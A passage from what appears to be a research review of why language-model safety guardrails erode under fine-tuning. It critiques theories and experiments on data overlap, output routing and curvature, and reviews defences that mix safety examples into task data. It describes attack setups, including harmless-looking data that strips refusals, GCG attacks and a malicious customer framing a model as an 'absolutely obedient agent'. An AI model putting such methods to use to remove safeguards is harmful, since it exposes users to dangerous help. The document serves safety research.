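The peak also depends on the size of the model relative to its data. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) studies linear regression on two tasks, where the second task keeps the first one's answers but randomly rotates a share α of the input dimensions. If the model has far more parameters than it needs, the worst-case forgetting on a normalised scale is α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions are rotated. If the model has barely enough parameters, the forgetting is 2α, which falls steadily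 as the tasks become more similar. A language model with billions of weights that is fine-tuned on a few thousand examples is probably closer to the first case, although nobody has established that the linear result applies to language models.

These peaks are consistent with the overlap hypothesis because they largely come from settings where the tasks have similar answers. The rotation experiment keeps the answers fixed, which corresponds to the right-hand column of the table above, where the dip at ρa = 0.5 is small. In Hiratani's formula, a dip appears only when ρb is above about 0.94. Refusing and helping are very different responses, so the left-hand column is the better comparison for a guardrail. There, the predicted damage increases steadily as the inputs become more similar.

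That prediction only partly matches the experiments. On Alpaca, random refusals usually gave the least durable guardrail, which does not fit a steady trend. A peak at intermediate similarity would not explain this, because a random subset mixes refusals with high, middling and low scores instead of containing only moderately similar ones.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) explains forgetting through features, the directions in a network's activations that represent particular concepts. If a new task uses none of the old features, training leaves them intact. Forgetting is worst when the new task uses the same features but needs them to have the opposite effect on the output. Old features can fade, which later layers can't undo, or later layers can become unable to use them, which further training can in principle repair. Whether a few safety examples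 could restore a guardrail's refusals would depend on which of these had happened.

Masip and colleagues identify an exception: weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all weights, can weaken old features that the new task never touches. Hsiung and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser designed to apply weight decay, so some erosion could happen even without overlap. However, the evidence from Masip and colleagues comes from a toy model and one small image network, and they describe the image network results as preliminary.

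The role of similarity also varies across continual learning. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) constructs a sequence of four tasks in which making some tasks less similar reduces forgetting. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of networks that learn from rewards, finds no statistically significant effect of similarity on its own and suggests that its influence depends on task complexity.

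### A theory of safety-aware fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues offer the theory closest to the guardrail problem. They analyze fine-tuning in which the provider takes steps to protect safety, and they measure the result with two gaps. The safety gap, Gs, is the model's average loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss that any model could reach on that data. The capability gap, Gf, is the same quantity for the task data. Smaller values are better for both.

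In their first strategy, the provider adds a penalty for forgetting safety:

total loss = task loss + λ × loss on proxy safety data

Proxy safety data are substitute examples, needed when the original safety data are unavailable, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Assuming that the model can represent all the target answers and that its log probabilities are bounded, Theorem 1 limits the safety gap after fine-tuning:

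Gs = O(1/λ) + O(difference in prompts) + O(difference in answers)

Each O(…) means at most a constant times the quantity inside. The differences are between the proxy data and the original safety data, with the difference in answers measured by both total variation and KL divergence. A stronger penalty and a closer proxy therefore give a better safety guarantee. The task data do not appear in the bound.

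They appear in Theorem 2, which limits the capability gap:

Gf ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL(x)

The sum runs over every prompt x that could occur in both the proxy safety data and the task data. D(x) is the probability of x in the proxy data, and KL(x) measures how much the proxy answers to x diverge from the task answers. If a tenth of the proxy data consists of shared prompts, the divergence on each is 2, and λ is 0.5, the capability gap is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the answers agree on every shared prompt, the bound is zero, so here too overlap matters only where the answers conflict.

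The second strategy keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's weights and needs no safety data. Theorem 3 states that

Gs ≤ L × ε + (safety gap before fine-tuning)

where L describes how quickly the safety loss can change near the aligned model. Theorem 4 states that

Gf ≤ (capability gap before fine-tuning) − |g|² / (2L′)

where g is the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model and L′ describes how sharply that loss curves. The proof needs ε to be large enough for a step of size |g|/L′. A larger gradient means more room to improve on the task. Neither theorem compares the two datasets.

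Chen and colleagues introduce their theory with the claim that "More context overlap leads to less safety after LLM fine-tuning," but their theorems support a weaker claim. Theorem 2 bounds the capability lost when a provider keeps a safety penalty, so with more overlap, keeping the model safe means giving up more capability. A provider unwilling to accept that loss might lower the penalty's weight, λ, and end up with a less safe model, but the drop in safety would then come from the provider's choice to weaken the penalty.

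Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty, which corresponds to λ = 0. The bound in Theorem 2 is then zero, so the model can learn the task fully. The first term in Theorem 1 grows without limit, so the theorem no longer guarantees any safety at any level of overlap. The theory therefore makes no prediction about the guardrails of models that Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned without a defence.

To test the theorems, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, whose answers come from GPT-4, and treated Orca as the original safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA and compared three proxies: Orca itself, Alpaca with its original answers, and the same Alpaca instructions with new answers from GPT-4. Orca gave the smallest safety gap, followed by the GPT-4 version of Alpaca. Since both versions of Alpaca have the same prompts, the difference in their safety gaps comes from the answers,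 as Theorem 1 predicts.

The overlap experiment used Orca as the proxy and tested five penalty strengths between 0.1 and 0.9. Fine-tuning on Commitpackft, a set of code-editing requests, gave the smallest capability gap. Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's, gave a larger one. This agrees with Theorem 2, although the two datasets differ in many ways besides their overlap with Orca.

The experiment provides little evidence about guardrails, because it measured loss on general instructions and did not count unsafe answers. A model can get slightly worse at imitating GPT-4's summaries without becoming more likely to help with a crime.

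### Fitting to a narrow set of examples

Hsiung and colleagues also blame the narrow range of the safety data, and write that a model "tends to fit narrowly" to task data whose examples closely resemble one another. In the extreme case, a narrow habit learned from the task data replaces the one learned from the safety data.

The evidence for this explanation covers the task data but not the refusals. The researchers' pilot showed that 100 closely similar harmless examples can do great damage. Their plots show how close each subset of refusals is to the task, but not how varied it is. To measure that variety, they could compute the average similarity between pairs of refusals within each subset, using vectors they already have.

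In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested for a different kind of narrowness, in the wording of refusals. They gave two aligned models 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless instructions and counted how often answers began with the same five words. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of the answers to harmless instructions and over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

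Researchers suspected that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to lose, since the model only has to attach one fixed string to anything harmful. A model learned a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and it learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. It did not learn to reproduce answers written for each request that quickly and accurately.

For the same four harmful requests, the gradient at the model's output layer also differed in size, measuring 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for request-specific answers. The gradient for request-specific answers was almost perpendicular to the one for the fixed refusal, with a cosine of −0.05. Training on request-specific answers thus called for a much smaller change to the model, probably because it could already produce similar text.

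Zhang and colleagues trained models either on hard refusals or on answers that explain why the specific request is harmful, then fine-tuned them further to see which guardrails lasted. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for three combinations of model and safety data.

| Safety prompts from | Type of answer | After safety training | After further fine-tuning |
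|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Hard refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Do Not Answer | Explanations | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | Hard refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | Explanations | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | Hard refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| BeaverTails | Explanations | 35.1 | 60.6 |

The models that had learned explanations ended up 16 to 19 points safer, but part of that advantage was there from the start. On Do Not Answer, the explaining model lost 29.9 points, slightly more than the refusing model's 25.6. It lost clearly less only on BeaverTails. The results therefore show that varied, specific answers make a better guardrail, but they are weaker evidence that such a guardrail erodes more slowly. The explanations were also longer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their gradient measurements do not separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and how natural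 the text is for the model.

This narrowness depends only on the refusals, not on the task. All the subsets Hsiung and colleagues used contain stock refusal phrases from Llama-2-7B-Chat. If such wording makes a guardrail fragile, the High-Sim, Random and Low-Sim guardrails would share that weakness, which would help explain why all three collapsed so far within five steps. Researchers could separate the effect of wording from that of similarity by building the High-Sim and Low-Sim subsets twice, once with stock refusals and once with explanations written for each request. If similarity matters in its own right, the Low-Sim guardrail should outlast the High-Sim one in both versions.

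## Can guardrails collapse without overlap?

If overlap were necessary, a guardrail would survive fine-tuning on any task whose data differed greatly from the safety-alignment data. Testing this requires measuring both how much safety a model loses and how closely the task data resemble the refusals it was trained on. Several studies report severe losses and explain them without overlap, but none measured that resemblance. They can therefore show that other mechanisms exist, but cannot rule out overlap.

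### Collapse after 100 random examples

Guo and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answered 6.2% of HEx-PHI requests unsafely. They trained one copy on 256 extra safety examples and another on about 10,000 harmful questions with refusals written by GPT-4o. Both copies then answered 0% unsafely. Full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples, which took about 25 weight updates, raised the unsafe rate to 85.7% for the first copy and 59.6% for the second. The other combinations of model, alignment set and task data, which included Qwen2.5-7B and Dolly, ended between 64% and 80%.

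The alignment data clearly made a difference. In all four pairings of model and task data, the copy with 256 extra safety examples started safer than the original model but ended up less safe. The number of refusals, their wording or their overlap with the task could each explain this. Guo and colleagues had the refusals but did not compare them with Alpaca. Their result shows that a harmless task can do great damage without anyone selecting its examples, but not that the damage can happen without overlap.

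The recipe also damaged the model's general knowledge. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, the original Llama model fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With LoRA, the Llama models' harmfulness scores after 100 examples were between 2.4% and 24.5%, and Qwen's were below 5%. Updates large enough to erase general knowledge may remove any guardrail, regardless of what its refusals looked like.

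Guo and colleagues also tested a related explanation, gradient conflict, in which guardrails collapse because a few harmless examples have gradients that happen to oppose refusal. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict using two published methods, one from He and colleagues and the other from Guan, Hu and colleagues. The table gives harmfulness scores (%) for Llama after fine-tuning.

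| Safety training | 100 random examples | Low conflict, He method | Low conflict, Guan method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 extra examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 extra examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

The random-example scores differ by up to 4 points from those in the main experiment, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Low-conflict examples usually did less damage, but every score stayed above 52%. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that guardrails can collapse without conflict.

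The He column may not reflect He and colleagues' full method. Guo and colleagues describe a ranking that compares each example's gradient only with the gradients of harmful answers. He and colleagues had found such a ranking unreliable on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and got a sensible order only after subtracting each example's similarity to refusals. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training on the 100 highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples.

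| Ranking | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to harmful answers | 46.6 | 53.1 | 4.9 | 47.9 |
| The same, minus similarity to refusals | 66.5 | 3.8 | 53.3 | 17.5 |

Random examples gave 13.0% on Alpaca and 8.2% on Dolly. Under the one-sided ranking, the Alpaca examples ranked safest were about four times as damaging as random ones. Under the two-sided ranking, 100 Alpaca examples left the guardrail almost intact. So the examples that Guo and colleagues chose as low-conflict with the He method may have conflicted with refusals. The Guan column has no such known fault, but it doesn't show whether conflict matters little or the ranking fails to capture it.

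### Refusal overruled instead of erased

Guo and colleagues propose that pre-training gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and that safety training mainly connects these representations to refusals, a step they call output routing. In their account, fine-tuning disturbs this connection in the last layers but leaves the representations in place.

Guo and colleagues first examined what the model favoured at each layer using the logit lens, a standard technique that applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to score every possible next word. For harmful requests, they took the highest score among refusal words and subtracted the highest among compliance words. In the aligned model, this margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance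 score rose earlier and further, so the margin never became positive.

To test for cause and effect, they used activation patching, which copies part of one model's computation into another:

1. Run the aligned model on a harmful request and save its hidden state after a chosen layer, at the position where the answer starts.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the same request and overwrite its hidden state at that point with the saved one.
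3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure the margin between refusal and compliance.

The effect of the patch is

(patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

If the fine-tuned model's margin were −4 and the aligned model's were +6, a patch that raised the fine-tuned model's margin to +5 would have an effect of 90%. The measured effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. Copying in the other direction, from the fine-tuned model to the aligned one, turned the aligned model's margin negative.

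The final-layer figure is less informative than it looks, because only a normalisation step and the conversion into word scores follow that layer. A model that receives another model's final hidden state will therefore give almost the same first word as that model, wherever the difference between them arose. The smaller effects at earlier layers are better evidence, because they suggest that late computation in the fine-tuned model can override a hidden state from the aligned model.

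Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to changes in the weights. For a given direction in weight space, they squared the slope of each refusal's log-probability and averaged the squares over 100 harmful requests. The Fisher information matrix, F, gives this average for every direction, and the sharpness is the largest of these averages. Safety training cut the sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for a model trained on science questions.

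The rise in sharpness could equally be a symptom of the fragility, though they interpret it as the cause. The slopes are small when a model gives the refusal a high probability and large when it does not. A model that has stopped refusing should therefore show higher sharpness on refusals, whatever made it stop.

The guardrail was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the harmfulness score back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Starting every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", which requires no training, lowered the score from 85.7% to 34.9% for the copy with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the copy with 10,000.

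This quick recovery fits the idea that the underlying knowledge survives. But Zhang and colleagues found that models learn stock refusals very quickly, so quick recovery alone is weak evidence that anything survived. Giving the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training would have been a useful control. The checks on the repaired models covered knowledge and reading comprehension, which would not show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

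Output routing and the overlap hypothesis could both be true, since task data that resemble the refusals might disturb the last layers more than other data do. Output routing explains where the damage occurs, while the overlap hypothesis is about which pairs of datasets cause more of it.

### Updates that bend towards the guardrail

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a reason why fine-tuning on a task that initially has no effect on refusals could still destroy them. Refusal seems to depend strongly on only a small number of directions in weight space. If an update pointed in a random direction among n dimensions, d sensitive directions would receive on average a share d/n of its squared length. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 8 billion weights, that share is one part in 8 million. Updates from unrelated tasks should therefore largely miss the sensitive directions, but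 the paper argues that this is true only at the start of fine-tuning.

Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the aligned model, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short training time t, the weights have changed by about

−t × g + ½ × t² × Hg

The first term is a straight line away from the start. The second bends the path, and it can point into the sensitive directions even when g does not. The paper calls its three requirements the Alignment Instability Condition:

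- A few directions account for nearly all the sensitivity of the safety behaviour.
- The task gradient starts almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The bending term Hg has a substantial component along them.

The paper derives that, under these conditions, the safety loss grows at least in proportion to t⁴, because the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with t² and the loss grows with the square of that distance.

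A made-up example with two weights shows the effect. The weight x is a harmless direction and y is a sensitive one, with a safety loss of 500y². The task loss is −x − xy. At x = y = 0, the task pushes only on x. As x grows, the −xy term starts to push on y as well, so early in training x is about t and y is about ½t², where t is training time. A task with the loss −x − 0.1y would instead push on y from the start.

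| Training time t | Safety loss, path that bends | Safety loss, direct push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16 on the bending path and by 4 on the direct one. The bending path does less damage than the direct one early in training but more later, which could make a collapse look sudden.

The derivation treats training as a smooth flow instead of a series of noisy steps. It also assumes that the aligned model already matches the ideal safety behaviour exactly, although an appendix relaxes this assumption. More importantly, the paper assumes the bending condition without measuring it, because the second derivatives of a large model take too much computation.

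The proof also has a gap, because it subtracts an error that can be as large as a constant times t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. This matters because the region of safe weights can be curved. Suppose the safety loss in the example were 500 × (y − ½x²)². Its curvature at the starting point is the same, so all three conditions still hold, but the path now follows the floor of a curved valley. At t = 0.4 the loss is about 0.005 instead of 3.2. The fourth-power law therefore needs a further assumption that rules out such valleys, and the paper's conclusion that damage is "structurally inevitable" is too strong.

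In the same theory, overlap can also cause damage. If the task gradient has a substantial component along the sensitive directions from the start, as in the last column of the table, the safety loss grows with t² immediately. This would happen with task data that activate the same weights as the refusals but call for a different response. The paper sets this case aside as the simpler one. On this theory, collapse doesn't require overlap, but overlap makes the early damage worse.

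### A score for movement along sensitive directions

For each block of weights, the paper's Overlap Score for movement along the sensitive directions is

Overlap Score = Δwᵀ F Δw

where Δw is the change in the weights, compressed to 4,096 numbers by a random projection, and F is the Fisher matrix. If two directions had sensitivities of 100 and 1 and the weights moved by 0.1 and 0.5 along them, the score would be 100 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25. The smaller movement contributes most of it.

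The paper computed F from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, not from the data used to align the test models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Computing F also requires the weight change produced by fine-tuning, so a provider would have to run the fine-tuning first.

The models fine-tuned on seven datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average grades for the Llama model were:

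| Task data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful pairs | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was higher for the harmful pairs and the two sets of bad advice than for the harmless tasks. But Alpaca Top 100, the examples that He and colleagues had selected by gradient, scored about the same as the harmless tasks even though it was as damaging as the bad advice. The paper suggests that the random projection added noise or that Alpaca is too varied. Either way, the score missed the only dataset in the table that combined harmless content with serious damage, and a simple content filter might have caught the other damaging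 datasets.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. The paper's explanation is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, so the original Fisher matrix no longer describes which directions matter. The LoRA results are also evidence against the idea that collapse is inevitable, since SAMSum and the maths problems did not change the Llama model's grade.

### Claims that trace back to the same experiments

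*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also states that damage depends on the task and is "not similarity based". Its own experiments did not test this claim, which is an interpretation of work by He and colleagues and the earlier manuscript by Hsiung and colleagues. Neither supports the claim well, because He and colleagues found their damaging examples by similarity to harmful answers, and Hsiung and colleagues argue that similarity to the refusals matters.

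The opposite claim has a similar problem. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) write in one sentence of their introduction to *AlignGuard-LoRA* that overlap between the task data and the safety-alignment data speeds up the loss of alignment, citing Hsiung and colleagues. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* then credits the finding to Das and colleagues. These papers are not independent confirmations, because they all rely on the same set of experiments.

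Das and colleagues built a defence that splits each LoRA update into a part along sensitive directions and a remainder. It adds a penalty for movement along the sensitive part, and this penalty is weighted by a Fisher matrix much as in the Overlap Score. Further penalties keep the two parts from interfering with each other. The word "overlap" in the names of those further penalties refers to weight changes, not datasets.

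Das and colleagues report that their method reduced loss of alignment by up to 50% compared with ordinary fine-tuning on a Llama 3 model. Their test set, DriftCheck, has 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts. They did not vary how closely the task data resembled the alignment data. They computed their Fisher matrix from the task loss, so the directions it marks as sensitive matter for the task but may not matter for refusal. However, they did check that movement along these directions reduced the model's refusals.

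### Close to harmful answers, far from refusals

The two-sided ranking by He and colleagues seems to contradict the overlap hypothesis, mostly because they and Hsiung and colleagues use closeness in different senses. He and colleagues found that the most damaging examples were close to harmful answers and far from refusals, whereas Hsiung and colleagues found more damage when refusals were close to the task.

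A safety-alignment example joins a harmful request to a refusal, so a task example can resemble it in two ways. It can activate similar internal features, or it can call for a similar response. He and colleagues used the same harmful requests in both of their reference sets, once with compliant answers and once with safe ones. Their score for a task example is

(similarity to the harmful-answer gradient) − (similarity to the refusal gradient)

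Because the requests are the same, much of the topic's effect cancels out, and what remains mainly separates complying from refusing. The gradients also come from only the first ten tokens of each answer, where the model commits to complying or refusing.

In the linear toy model from the discussion of overwriting, let r be the cosine between a task input and a safety input, and suppose the model has not quite finished learning the refusal. If the gradients are scaled to length 1, as He and colleagues scaled theirs, their similarity is r when the task calls for the same response as the refusal and −r when it calls for the opposite. An unrelated task input has r = 0, so its gradient similarity is 0. The examples whose gradients are least similar to those of refusals are therefore the ones with the most similar inputs and the opposite response, which is the kind of overlap that erases refusals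 in the toy model.

The two findings are compatible if the hazard is overlap in features combined with conflict in responses, but not if it is closeness to refusals of any kind. Fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues ranked closest to refusals, relative to harmful answers, led to 3.8% harmful answers, far fewer than fine-tuning on random examples did. A provider who measured overlap by gradients and removed the examples closest to refusals would remove the safest ones.

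This reconciliation is an inference. The vectors that Hsiung and colleagues compared cannot show whether two examples call for opposite responses, and He and colleagues used ten harmful requests with safe answers as a stand-in for Meta's own refusals. Nobody has computed both measures on the same refusals and tasks.

Other experiments by He and colleagues suggest that some of the damage doesn't depend on the particular refusals a model learned. For example, the 100 Alpaca examples they chose using the smaller Llama 2 model's representations also damaged the guardrails of models from other families.

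| Model | Harmful answers, 100 random examples | Harmful answers, selected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 28.8% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Chat | 25.9% | 57.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 34.2% | 49.3% |

Meta and Google presumably used different safety data, although their models' refusals may still have much in common. Gemma's smaller gap could be due to less similar data, or to the model already being easier to damage.

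In the other experiment, He and colleagues took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote only the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The share of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The questions stayed the same, so topic cannot explain the increase. He and colleagues suggest that such data shift the first words of an answer away from a refusal. This fits the account by Guo and colleagues, in which refusing and complying compete at the first word. The result could also fit the overlap explanation if lists are closer to Meta's refusals than ordinary paragraphs are, as Hsiung and colleagues suspected when they designed their clustering pilot.

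### Texts that look unrelated

Reddy and colleagues showed that insecure code can have gradients similar to those of harmful answers unrelated to programming. This is a reason to distrust any similarity measure based on a text's surface features, but they compared the code with unsafe answers, not with safety-alignment data.

The link was also missing before fine-tuning. Before the Mistral model was trained on insecure code, an insecure example scored higher than a secure one only 43.1% of the time, which is below chance. After training, the figure was 86.5%. For the Qwen model, it rose only from 55.2% to 60.4%. Checking the original models would have given little warning, so two datasets with a low similarity score before fine-tuning may still interact later.

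For ordinary instruction data, the gradients were more useful before training. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to find the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a large public training set, whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They removed these examples, trained three small models on the rest, and attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

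| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random 20% removed | Most similar 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, and the gains are several times the standard errors. Similarity to unsafe answers therefore predicts some of the damage without using a model's own refusals. The prediction has limits, though, because removing 40% instead of 20% brought the Llama model back to 39.0%.

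The filter also removed many refusals. It cut about 40% of the examples from two subsets that contain harmful requests, twice the overall rate. One of the removed examples that Reddy and colleagues print is a one-sentence refusal. The filter, like the one-sided ranking that He and colleagues rejected, compares examples only with harmful answers, so it may partly detect shared subject matter. The models still became harder to attack. Because Tulu 3 contains safety data, the experiment cannot separate the effect of teaching a guardrail from the effect of eroding one.

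### Which features of the task data predict the damage?

Pandey and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.038) between the success of attacks on fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 and semantic similarity, one of the dataset features they examined. This isn't evidence against the overlap hypothesis, because they measured how similar each prompt was to its own answer and did not compare the datasets with any safety-alignment data.

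Other features correlated much more strongly with attack success. Attacks succeeded more often after training on data with longer answers (0.714) and more toxic prompts (0.708), and less often when the answers had a more varied vocabulary (−0.714). Pandey and colleagues estimated that 93% of the effect of prompt toxicity passed through changes in the model's hidden states during training, which they take as a sign that toxic prompts weaken a model by shifting its representations.

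The evidence for these links is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The reported p-value for a correlation of 0.714 is 0.0009, which corresponds to 18 data points, presumably six datasets times three attack methods. But a dataset's features are the same for all three attacks, so there are only six independent cases, and with six the p-value would be about 0.11. The two openly harmful datasets also have the most toxic prompts and the longest answers, and they did by far the most damage, so the correlations may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data.

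The same method could test overlap if the researchers added each dataset's similarity to a set of refusals as a feature. Meta has not released the refusals used to train Llama 3.1, so the researchers would need proxy safety data or a model like the ones Guo and colleagues aligned themselves. They would also need many more than six datasets, most of them harmless.

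## When does it help for safety data to resemble the task data?

Hsiung and colleagues found that a guardrail usually weakened faster when the refusals used to train it resembled the task. By contrast, many designers of defences recommend mixing safety examples into the task data, and some rewrite those examples to look as much like the task as possible. According to *DataRx* (2026), a paper on choosing such examples, earlier studies linked the loss of safety to a mismatch between safety data and task data.

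The two views may be compatible because the refusals that Hsiung and colleagues varied came before fine-tuning, while the defences add examples during it. "Resemblance" can also refer to three different pairs of datasets:

- the mixed-in safety examples and the original safety-alignment data
- the mixed-in safety examples and the task data
- the original safety-alignment data and the task data

The overlap hypothesis is only about the original safety-alignment data and the task data.

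### Imitating the original alignment data

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model could protect the guardrail by repeating the examples that built it, but developers rarely release them. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had each model write its own proxy safety data. The idea comes from continual learning, where a network rehearses self-generated examples of an old task while it learns a new one. The method has four steps:

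1. Prompt the aligned model to write safety-related requests, then collect its answers to them.
2. Remove requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off topic.
3. Find the unsafe answers with a safety classifier and replace them with safe ones.
4. Mix the examples into the task data so that they make up 10% of the total. Where possible, half of them should be requests that the model first answered unsafely.

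Fang and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The five tasks were two sets of maths problems, a sentence-completion test, a pronoun-resolution test and a set of medical questions. They ran each experiment three times and measured the share of unsafe answers to requests from four safety datasets. For comparison, they mixed in two public safety datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning, averaged over the five tasks.

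| Safety data mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| AEGIS | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original alignment data | 0.60 | not public | not public | not public |
| Written by the model | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

The self-written examples made every model safer than fine-tuning without safety data, and usually lowered task accuracy by less than a percentage point. On OLMo 2, the only one of the four models with public alignment data, they worked about as well as the original data. BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe, which Fang and colleagues attribute to low-quality or noisy examples. Hsiung and colleagues had built strong guardrails from BeaverTails questions, but with answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the dataset's answers are more likely to be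 the problem than its questions.

Fang and colleagues also measured how closely each dataset resembled OLMo 2's original alignment data, using MAUVE, which compares two collections of text as a whole and gives a score between 0 and 1. The self-written examples scored 0.455 for requests and 0.646 for answers, compared with 0.316 and 0.219 for AEGIS and 0.309 and 0.265 for BeaverTails.

They conclude that the self-written data are a reliable proxy for the originals, which fairly describes the scores. It's less clear that the resemblance protects the model. AEGIS and BeaverTails are about equally far from the original data, yet OLMo 2 gave more than five times as many unsafe answers after training with BeaverTails as with AEGIS.

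A test on Llama 3 is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. When Fang and colleagues discarded the requests that the model had answered unsafely and mixed only the rest into the fine-tuning data, 4.99% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, not far below the 6.28% without any safety data. When they kept those requests and corrected the answers, the figure was 0.58%. Their theoretical argument, which builds on Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1, assumes that the answers come from the model itself. The corrected answers don't meet that assumption, yet including them accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe answers.

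For Llama 3, the method seems to strengthen the model's weak spots with extra safety training more than it preserves an old guardrail. Before fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, the model gave unsafe answers to 10.5% of requests from WildJailbreak, one of the four safety datasets. After fine-tuning, this rose to 22.88% without a defence and fell below 1% with the self-written examples. Some of that gain might be exaggerated safety, which scores for task accuracy and unsafe answers would not show. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) and Bianchi and colleagues both report this side effect when a model trains on too many safety examples.

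More safety data did not always make the models safer. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of self-written examples from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that the additional data blurred the model's safety boundaries. Alternatively, the corrected examples may have run out, since unsafe answers typically made up less than a tenth of what the models wrote.

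### Imitating the format of the task

In *Do as I do (Safely)* (preprint June 2024, ICLR 2025), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues made the safety examples resemble the customer's data instead. The study covers tasks with a correct answer, such as multiple-choice questions, and most of the experiments use Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Models fine-tuned on these tasks with the usual prompt for each of seven datasets gave no harmful answers on the main test set, a collection of harmful instructions, so there was no damage to repair. The models became harmful when Eiras and colleagues acted as a malicious customer, using another model to turn the questions into commands with full-sentence answers and adding a prompt that cast the fine-tuned model as an "absolutely obedient agent". Up to 84% of the answers to harmful instructions were then harmful, although OpenAI's moderation filter flagged at most 0.61% of the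 training examples.

Their defence, Paraphrase, starts from the safety examples of Bianchi and colleagues. Given four of the customer's examples, a language model rewrites a safety example in the customer's format and phrasing while keeping the content of the safe response. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under the combined manipulation. Safety examples were mixed in at a rate of 50% for the Llama models and 10% for GPT-3.5.

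| Model and task | No safety data | Original safety examples | Rewritten safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, HellaSwag | 84.4 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 51.9 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, PIQA | 79.8 | 77.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PIQA | 65.0 | 54.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5, PIQA | 28.3 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

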